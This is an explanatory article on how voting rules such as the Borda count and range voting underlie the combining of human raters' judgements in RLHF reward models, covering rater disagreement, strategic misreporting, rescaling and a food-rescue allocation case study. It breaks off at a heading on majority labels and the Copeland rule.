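# Borda count and range voting for combining human preferences in AI systems, and how they can be manipulated

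## Raters, ballots and voting rules

The Borda count and range voting are rules for combining many people's judgements into one result. Under the Borda count, each person ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Under range voting, each person scores the options on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest total or mean wins. Both rules come from the study of elections, which is part of social choice theory. AI developers face the same task when they ask several people, here called raters, to judge the same model answers, because the raters disagree and the training method needs one number per answer.

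Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and then scored 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages, using a shared 5-point rubric covering eight qualities. Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on that quality, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. According to the interviews, they differed because the first psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional, while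 the colleague accepted any answer that did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement between raters that look the same in the data. Noise comes from lapses of attention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, and better instructions reduce it. Signal is disagreement that arises because the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for both in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. They found opposed preferences in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In the disagreements they examined by hand, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Mistakes in the answers,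 which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively.

What an average means depends on whether raters differ because of error or because they want different things. If each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, the errors tend to cancel, and the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so four times as many raters halve it. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the mean also settles down as more raters join, but its value depends on the make-up of the group and would shift if more people who prefer short answers were recruited. The strict psychiatrist gives nearly every answer a 2, which lowers nearly every average by the same amount, so the order of the answers on that quality depends almost entirely on the other two raters. The choice to average therefore affects whose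 view counts and how much. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when raters inherently disagree, fitting one score per answer stops being pure estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences.

### Ballots and the rules that combine them

An option is something raters judge, such as one of four answers (A, B, C and D) to the same prompt. A ballot is what one rater reports about the options. The table shows the ballots of five raters, each as both a ranking from best to worst and a score from 0 to 10 for each answer.

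| Rater | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A, C, D, B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | B, C, D, A | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | B, D, C, A | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Scores, unlike rankings, record how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. Rater 1 puts A only 2 points above B, while Rater 5 puts B 6 points above A. A third kind of ballot, the most common in AI training, is a set of pairwise choices such as "A over B".

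A voting rule is a procedure that takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner or an order. Plurality, the simplest rule, elects the option with the most first places, which here is A with three. A majority prefers one option to another when more raters rank the first above the second than the second above the first. Here, four of the five raters prefer B to C. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. A is the Condorcet winner here, beating every other option three to two, even though Raters 4 and 5 both put it last. The argument over whether a rule should elect the Condorcet winner began with Borda and Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes it as still unsettled.

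Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 rankings of three options, in which the majorities form a cycle: A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8. The Borda count elects C from these ballots. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by dropping its narrowest majority, elects B. All three rules are defensible, so "what the raters want" is undefined until someone chooses a rule.

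### How pairwise choices train a model

Developers train language models on raters' ballots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a model that can already follow instructions.

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices, so that it gives any answer a numerical score.
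3. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF today as one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF is used largely for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagree on these.

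Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

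L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

summed over all recorded choices. A choice adds little to the loss when the chosen answer already leads by a wide margin, and a lot when it trails. If the five raters above compared only A and B, three would choose A and two B. The best-fitting lead for A would be the one that yields a probability of 60%, which is log(1.5), or about 0.41.

The last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

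average r − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's. The number β sets how strongly training pushes toward higher reward. At the exact optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are multiplied by exp(β × (r(A) − r(B))). For the three-to-two split, that factor is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that, because of this magnification, aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the language model.

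The formula treats a divided group the same as a group of like-minded but careless raters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume everyone's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models in the standard way, the models separated disputed pairs of answers about as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed, even with every individual judgement in the training data. RLHF therefore applies a voting rule even if nobody chose one, and under idealised conditions that rule ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would.

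### Misreporting and the limits of any rule

So far every ballot has been sincere. Misreporting means giving a ballot that differs from one's true preferences in order to get a better result. For example, a rater might mark down a good answer because they want future models to share their politics. Random clicks by a tired rater don't count, because they aren't an attempt to change the result. Conitzer and Walsh give a minimal example under plurality in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among a, b and c, and ties are broken alphabetically. One votes for a and one for b. The third prefers c, then b, then a. If the third voter honestly votes for c, there is a three-way tie and a wins, which is that voter's worst result. If they vote for b instead, b wins.

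A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Majority vote between two options has this property, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. With more than two options, hardly any rules do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, each proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules that take a ranking from each rater, allow every possible ranking, and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can each win under some set of ballots, and no rater is a dictator whose favourite among those options always wins, then the rule is not strategyproof, because some rater can gain by misreporting under some set of true preferences.

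The case of two raters, Ann and Ben, shows where the incentive to misreport comes from. Ben's menu is the set of options he could make win by changing his ballot while Ann's stays fixed. Under a strategyproof rule, Ben's honest ballot must win him his favorite option on the menu, or he would misreport to get it. The menu always includes Ann's first choice, and it cannot depend on anything else in her ballot, because otherwise she would gain by reordering her lower choices. Suppose Ann's first choice is A and the menu holds A and B but not C. If Ann's true order is A, C, B and Ben's is C, B, A, then Ben cannot get C, so B wins, which Ann likes least. If Ann had put C first, C would have won because both ballots ranked it first. Ann gains by misreporting, so a strategyproof rule cannot produce this menu. The menu must therefore hold either A alone, which makes Ann the dictator, or every option,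 which makes Ben the dictator, so any rule that gives both of them real power will sometimes reward misreporting.

The theorem is about rankings, but score ballots face the same limit. Gibbard derived the voting result from a more general one about game forms, meaning any procedure in which each person picks an action, such as filling in a score sheet, and the actions together determine the outcome. A game form cannot guarantee every participant an action that is best whatever the others do, unless one person can dictate the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes.

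Approval voting is range voting with only two scores, approve and do not approve. In this example, a rater prefers A to B and B to C. If the other raters have given A three approvals, B three and C one, the rater should approve only A, because approving B as well would tie A and B. If the others have given A one approval, B three and C three, the rater should approve both A and B, because approving only A would leave B and C tied. Both ballots respect the rater's true order, so neither is a lie in the ordinary sense, but the rater has to guess how the others voted to choose between them.

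Conitzer and Walsh review ways to avoid the theorems' conclusions by relaxing their conditions. If the options lie along a line, say from shortest to longest answer, and every rater likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal, then choosing the median rater's favourite is strategyproof. But nobody can make raters' preferences take that shape. Randomness offers limited help, because a later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a strategyproof random rule amounts to a lottery over rules that either depend on a single ballot or leave only two options in play. Strategyproofness also has drawbacks in model training.

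### What the theorems leave open

The theorems guarantee that an opportunity to misreport exists somewhere. How often one arises is a separate matter. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that with three options a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) extends the result to any larger number of options. For n voters and k options, the chance that random rankings offer someone a profitable misreport is at least

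ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶),

where ε is the share of cases in which the rule differs from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. For five raters and four answers this floor is below 1 in 10¹⁸⁵. It matters to theorists because it shrinks only polynomially as n and k grow. As an estimate of real frequency it is useless, and real preferences are not random rankings anyway.

The number of raters affects how easily a coalition can change the result. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of rules and under some assumptions about the votes, a coalition that grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate has a chance of changing the result that approaches zero, while one that grows faster can almost always change it. A lone rater among thousands therefore has almost no influence over a single pooled vote. But in datasets such as MultiPref, only a handful of people judge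 each pair of answers, so one rater can more easily change the result for that pair.

Manipulation also requires information about the other ballots. The classic theorems in effect assume that the misreporting voter knows all of them, which few raters do. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 small neural networks to cast one strategic ballot in elections of 5 to 21 voters, using only partial information of the kind a poll might provide. The networks readily learned to exploit the Borda count but had little success against instant runoff, although a manipulator with full information can profit from that rule too.

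Some misreporting does no harm. When voters abandon a third candidate who has no chance of winning, the winner may be the one a runoff would have chosen. But Conitzer and Walsh also describe cases where a widely liked option loses only because everyone expects it to, and where less informed voters cast less effective ballots than better informed ones. They add that after such a vote, nobody can tell how popular the losing option was. This last problem may be the most serious one in AI training, because the ballots are the reward model's only evidence of what the raters wanted.

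## Collecting judgements and computing the two scores

A voting rule can use only the information raters put on their ballots, so the choice of ballot comes before the choice of rule. Raters can rank all the options, choose between two at a time, or score each one.

### What each ballot records

A full ranking of m options settles m(m − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers settles six and ranking ten settles 45. But the rater has to read every answer and keep them all in mind. A ranking also leaves out absolute quality, so the best of four dangerous answers gets first place, just as the best of four excellent ones does.

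Pairwise choices are easier, because the rater compares only two answers at a time. But ten answers make 45 pairs, so developers tend to collect choices for only some of them, often from different people. Separate choices can also contradict each other, as when a rater chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A, which a ranking makes impossible. And a choice, like a ranking, doesn't record how strong a preference is, so a mild liking for shorter sentences counts as much as a strong objection to an insult.

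Scores record both strength and absolute quality, and a rater can score one answer without seeing the others. Scores can be converted into a ranking (with ties where two scores are equal), and a ranking into pairwise choices, but neither conversion can be reversed. However, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that raters often don't know how to express an answer's success as a number, even on a scale with only a few steps. It proposes asking for their willingness to pay instead, and using the amount to measure the strength of a preference. Money is a familiar unit, but the same sum means less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

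The form of the ballot can also change the preferences people report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 1971 experimental finding that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher number when they rate both. A developer who switches from choices to scores may therefore get a different ranking from the same raters, even before applying a voting rule.

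### Careless answers and strategic ones

Some ballots record no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference to report in 25 of the cases. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. Someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 once and a 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

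*PluriHarms* (2026) contains 150 prompts, each rated for harm by 100 people on a scale from 0 to 100. Where two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

To measure how such raters affect a group result, the researchers computed an inconsistency ratio, which compares the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread within random sets of prompts that the same person rated. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the prompts.

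That headline probably overstates the effect of filtering. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Similarly, the 13-point gap is between the two halves, and removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

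Even 11% is a lot of safety labels to change by choosing different raters, and the new labels may not be better. The ratio measures spread across different prompts, and *PluriHarms* by design includes prompts that range from mild to severe. A careful rater who separates a minor privacy breach from a grave one will also have a wide spread, and may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

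Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct check. The same researchers recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

Repeating items identifies careless raters, but a strategic rater can score them consistently. For example, someone who marks down every answer that criticises a party they favour will give the same low score each time. Scores that favour one result don't prove intent either, since the inconsistent raters in *PluriHarms* were also more lenient as a group. Better evidence would come from changing what raters know about the other ballots or about how the developer will count them, because that gives strategic raters, but not careless ones, a reason to respond.

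### The Borda count in three forms

The ballots below, again from five raters judging four answers, replace the earlier ones from here on. All of them are sincere.

| Rater | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | A, B, C, D | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | B, A, C, D | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | B, C, D, A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A Borda count is usually computed by place. With m options, the option in place k on a ballot earns m − k points, so the four places here earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. A gets three points from each of the first three raters, two from Rater 4 and none from Rater 5, for a total of 11. B gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12, C gets 6 and D gets 1. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. A is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats C and D by four to one.

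The second way is to count pairwise wins. Each row of the next table shows how many raters prefer one option to each of the others.

| Option | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 5 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The totals are the same because an option's points on one ballot are simply the number of rivals it beats there. Adding up by rater or by rival gives the same sum:

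Borda(x) = Σᵢ (m − placeᵢ(x)) = Σ_y N(x, y),

where i runs over the raters, y runs over the rivals of x, and N(x, y) is the number of raters who prefer x to y. A developer who has only pairwise choices can therefore compute a Borda count without ever asking for a ranking, provided every rater has judged every pair.

Dividing an option's wins by its number of contests gives the third form. With n raters, each option takes part in n(m − 1) contests, here 15. B wins 12 of them, or 80%, A wins 73%, C 40% and D 7%. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes this as an option's expected win rate against a random alternative. A randomly chosen rater has an 80% chance of preferring B to a randomly chosen rival.

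B wins even though most raters prefer A, because the Borda count depends on how many options lie between two others. The first three raters each put A one place above B, which gives A a lead of three points. Rater 4 puts B one place above A, which gives B one point back. Rater 5 puts B first and A last, with C and D between them, which gives B three more, so B finishes one point ahead. The rule in effect treats the two answers between B and A as a sign that Rater 5 feels strongly, although nobody asked how strongly Rater 5 felt.

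The result therefore depends on which other answers are on the ballot. If D drops out and places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, Rater 5 puts B only two points ahead of A, and A and B tie at 7. If C drops out as well, A wins by 3 to 2. No rater has changed their mind about A and B. Adding a near-copy of an option already on the ballot can shift a result in the same way.

### Ties and gaps in the ballots

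Real ballots often contain ties. The usual remedy is to split the points for the tied places equally, so two answers tied for first get 2.5 points each. This is the same as counting a tie as half a win for each answer in a pairwise comparison. The points on each ballot still add up to six. If both answers got the full three points, raters could hand out more points by declaring ties.

Missing places matter more. Suppose the first three raters name only A and leave the rest of the ballot blank, while Raters 4 and 5 still rank all four. There are at least three ways to count the short ballots:

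- The named option gets three points and the blanks get none. A wins by 11 to 6 over B.
- The named option gets three points and the blanks share the remaining three, one each. A wins by 11 to 9.
- The lowest option that a rater ranks gets one point, the next gets two, and so on, while blanks get none. A short ballot then gives its favourite only one point, while a full ballot gives four. B wins by 8 to 7.

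The three raters gain from leaving B off their ballots under the first two methods, much as they would from burying B (ranking it lower than they truly place it), but leaving B off hurts them under the third. Whoever runs the count should choose the method before seeing the ballots.

Pairwise data usually have a different kind of gap, because some pairs get many judgements and others get none. It is safer to compute an option's win rate against each rival and then average those rates equally than to divide its total wins by its total contests. If C had only been compared with D, the second method would have given it 100% for winning all five contests, putting it ahead of B. If nobody has judged a pair, a statistical model has to fill in the missing rate, so the result depends partly on that model's assumptions.

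### Range voting

Range voting adds up the scores in the table, which run from 0 to 10. A gets 10 + 10 + 10 + 8 + 0 = 38, B gets 7 + 7 + 7 + 10 + 10 = 41, C gets 16 and D gets 2. B wins again, this time because of how far apart the raters scored the answers. The first three raters put B only three points below A, while Rater 5 puts A ten points below B.

Dividing the totals by five gives means of 8.2 for B and 7.6 for A, so the order stays the same. Totals and means can rank answers differently when some scores are missing. A total counts a blank as zero, which puts an answer that few people have seen at a disadvantage. A mean ignores blanks, so an answer with a single score of 10 would beat B. Requiring a minimum number of scores per answer limits this problem.

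The Borda count is a restricted form of range voting. With four options, every rater must use the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 once each. This removes all differences in how raters use the scale, along with any information those differences contain.

### Whether one person's 7 equals another's

Suppose Rater 5 dislikes giving high marks and halves every score, giving 5 to B, 2.5 to C, 1 to D and 0 to A. The order and proportions stay the same, but B's total drops to 36 and A wins with 38. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Rater 5 cares half as much as the scores in the table suggest or cares just as much and marks cautiously. In the first case, A deserves to win under a rule that adds up strength of preference, but in the second it wins only because of a marking habit.

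This is an old dispute in economics and philosophy. The best-known argument for adding up people's preferences is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group's preferences over risky prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Then the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it concerns utilities, which may be quite different from the numbers people write on a rating form.

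Sceptics say that no observation could show that two people's 7s stand for the same amount of satisfaction. Supporters of range voting often reply that scores need no shared meaning, because a point adds the same amount to the total whoever gives it. That gives raters equal voting power, but it doesn't establish that the option with the highest total satisfies them most, and this claim is a large part of the case for using scores instead of rankings.

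People rating AI responses may also be scoring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Written descriptions of each point on the scale help only partly. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues applied the same rubric differently.

### What rescaling does

Rescaling is meant to correct for marking habits by changing each rater's scores before they are added up. Most methods replace a score s with a + b × s, where a and b differ from rater to rater. If everyone scores every option, a does not affect the order, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. The multiplier b can change the order, because it weights that rater's scores.

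If raters score different answers, a matters as well. An answer given to a strict rater gets a low mean score. Subtracting each rater's own average corrects for this, as long as the raters received answers of similar quality. If one rater received worse answers than the others, the correction also removes that real difference in quality.

A common method stretches each rater's scores to fill the whole scale:

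new score = 10 × (score − rater's lowest) / (rater's highest − rater's lowest).

This turns Rater 5's halved scores back into the originals, and B wins again. It also stops raters from gaining influence by using more of the scale than others, though they can still gain some by exaggerating (moving scores towards the ends of the scale). But it treats weak preferences as strong ones. A rater who sees almost no difference and gives 6, 6, 6 and 5 ends up with 10, 10, 10 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation of each rater's scores has the same drawback.

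Rescaling also removes one of range voting's main attractions, which is that dropping an option doesn't change the other options' totals. Without rescaling, A, B and C still total 38, 41 and 16 after D is dropped. If the developer drops D and then rescales the remaining scores, the first three raters' lowest score, C's 3, becomes 0, and their 7 for B becomes about 5.7. Rater 4's score for A falls from 8 to 7.5. A now wins with 37.5 to B's 37.1. If the developer also drops C, rescaling gives each rater's preferred answer 10 and the other 0, so A wins by 30 to 20, matching the three-to-two majority.

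Raters may do the same thing in their heads. If the first three raters had never seen D, they might have given C a 0 and B less than 7. The guarantee that dropping an option changes nothing therefore covers only scores already given, and it can fail if a developer collects new scores for a shorter list.

### A food charity that used the Borda count

Most AI developers never announce a voting rule, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Over a year, they and the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built a system to recommend who should get each donation.

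People could not rank hundreds of organisations for every donation, so the researchers built a model of each participant's preferences to do it. In a one-hour session, each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature. For every new donation, 23 models each ranked all the eligible organisations, a Borda count combined the rankings, and a member of staff chose from the top twelve.

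The system weighted votes by group, using the average of the weights participants suggested: 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. It included three staff members and six donors, so one staff member's ranking counted more than eight times as much as one donor's.

The researchers tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. The charity's staff had spread the food very unevenly, with a Gini index of 68 on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. The system's choices lowered the index to 42 and the median distance from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The system as a whole did well, but the results are weak evidence about the Borda count, because the test compared the system with human dispatchers and random allocation, not with another voting rule.

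The project also showed that the way people are asked for their judgements can change the answer. Fifteen participants wrote explicit scoring rules in addition to making pairwise choices. One staff member's pairwise choices stressed practical matters such as travel time, while her written rule favoured recipients in poorer areas. She chose the model built from her pairwise choices because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Five of the 15 people who chose between their two models preferred the rule they had written.

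Lee and colleagues picked the Borda count because it is simple and tolerates errors in the models. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove this tolerance in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They assume that each voter has a true ranking, that the model predicts it with random errors, and that larger errors are less likely. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that such errors swap them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The paper also gives a case in which every rule that follows consistent pairwise majorities, including ranked pairs, is likely to swap two options despite clear margins. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that the Borda count preserves results under random errors better than any other rule in a broad class of ranked methods.

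The proof requires a clear margin, but in the running example B leads A by only one point. If a sixth rater ranked the four answers at random, A would overtake B a quarter of the time and tie with it another quarter. The proof also covers only random errors. A sixth rater who wanted A to win could ensure it by ranking A first and B last.

Lee and colleagues thought it "virtually impossible" for participants to gain by such strategies, because each person's model would vote on many unpredictable donations. This argument is fair for attempts to steer one particular delivery, but weaker for attempts to get a larger share over time. For instance, a pantry in a very poor area could answer every question as though poverty mattered more to it than it does, and expect to benefit on average. The researchers acknowledged that the question needed real-world testing.

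They described field deployment as their next step. In the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), who worked on the project, still presented the results on historical data. Alexandros Psomas, who also worked on it, later addressed a similar problem in Indiana without using voting. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform, deployed in April 2024, that matches truck drivers carrying rejected food with food banks. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further on average than on their best possible route. The designers set the balance between fairness and distance themselves, whereas in Pittsburgh the participants' models had voted on it.

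Wojtowicz and colleagues later used the Pittsburgh choices to fit a separate preference model to each participant. They found that people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, and less about which direction was better. A Borda count can pick up such differences only through the order of the options. But the researchers inferred the strength of preferences from the choices, using a Bradley–Terry model in which more predictable choices imply stronger preferences. This model can't distinguish a careless participant from one who doesn't much care.

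## Finding the voting rule inside a trained reward model

Developers rarely state which voting rule their reward model applies, but it can usually be identified from what the ballots record, whether anyone combines them before training, and which loss the training minimises. The table shows four combinations and the result each would produce for the previous section's five raters, assuming the model can give each answer any score.

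| Training data | Loss | Voting rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's pairwise choices | Bradley–Terry | Borda count | 3.29 | 3.59 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Every rater's scores | Squared error | Range voting | 7.6 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Every rater's scores | Absolute error | Highest median | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| One majority label per pair | Bradley–Terry | Copeland rule | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

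The first three rows list the rewards the model would learn, and the last lists majority wins. B ranks first in the top two rows and A in the bottom two, although the raters and their preferences are the same in all four.

### Why pooled choices give a Borda count

Most developers pool their raters' choices into one dataset and fit rewards to it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Here P(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer answer x to answer y, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a rater prefers an answer whose reward is higher by t. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. The proof, adapted from Halpern and colleagues, has four steps.

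1. The pair x and y adds −P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)) to the loss. As r(x) rises, this amount changes at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), which is the share of raters the model predicts will prefer x, minus the share who do.
2. At the lowest point of the loss, these rates add up to zero for each answer, so Σ_y σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y P(x, y). The right-hand side is x's Borda count divided by the number of raters. In other words, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins.
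3. Add ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the left-hand side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)) and z runs over all the answers, including x.
4. The function f is the same for every answer, and it rises as t rises. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward, and the other way round.

The running example shows the second step. With the rewards in the table, the model predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, beats C 85% of the time and beats D 97% of the time. That adds up to about 2.4 wins per rater, which matches B's 12 points from five raters. A's predicted wins add up to 2.2, which matches its 11 points. To get these totals right, the model has to predict that most raters prefer B to A, even though 60% prefer A, because the comparisons with C and D outweigh the direct one.

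B's lead is only 0.30, but with β at 10, the last stage of RLHF multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 20. If the raters had compared only A and B, the same training would have favoured A.

Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in the second step in a 1929 paper on chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace its later rediscoveries, which all assumed that the choices came from a Bradley–Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement about rankings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF and showed that it holds whatever causes raters to disagree, including anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. It also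 noted that raters have the same incentive to misreport their preferences as voters in a Borda count.

The proof assumes enough choices to reveal the true shares and a loss with a minimum. If every rater put B first, the loss would keep falling as B's reward grew and never reach a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single solution and preserves the Borda order. The proof also assumes that each answer can take any reward and that all answers are compared with the same alternatives, but these two assumptions often fail in practice.

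Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a reward model, but the voting rule stays the same. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting. They add that leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit also, in effect, use Borda scores.

It is debatable whether the Borda count is a good rule to have adopted by accident. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, while the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins by 7 points to 6, which the paper calls counter-intuitive. But two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so red is a reasonable compromise. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and report the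 classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Ratings, means and medians

When raters give scores, developers can train the reward model to predict them. Under squared error, the loss for one answer is Σᵢ (r − sᵢ)², where r is the model's prediction and sᵢ is rater i's score. Its derivative is 2 Σᵢ (r − sᵢ), which is zero when r is the mean of the scores. The model therefore ranks answers by mean score, as range voting does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that least-squares regression recovers the average utility of each answer, however much the raters differ.

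Changing the loss changes the voting rule. Under absolute error, Σᵢ |r − sᵢ|, the reward that minimizes the loss is the median score. A's scores are 10, 10, 10, 8 and 0, so its median is 10, and B's is 7. If rater 5 had given A a 9 instead of a 0, A's median would still be 10.

Cleaning the data can also change the voting rule. Suppose a developer discards the score furthest from each answer's mean as a likely error and averages the rest. A loses Rater 5's 0, which was a sincere objection, and B loses one of its two 10s, so A wins by 9.5 to 7.75. If the developer turns each rater's scores into pairwise choices before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, the result is a Borda count again.

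Each simulated safety label from PluriHarms is the majority verdict of five raters. If a rater's verdict depends on whether their score passes a fixed threshold, the majority verdict depends only on the median score, because at least three of the five scores pass the threshold exactly when the middle one does. With a threshold of 50, a prompt with scores of 100, 100, 40, 40 and 40 would be labeled harmless, although its mean score is 64. This matters for safety labels because two raters who see grave danger can't outvote three who see a little.

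### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

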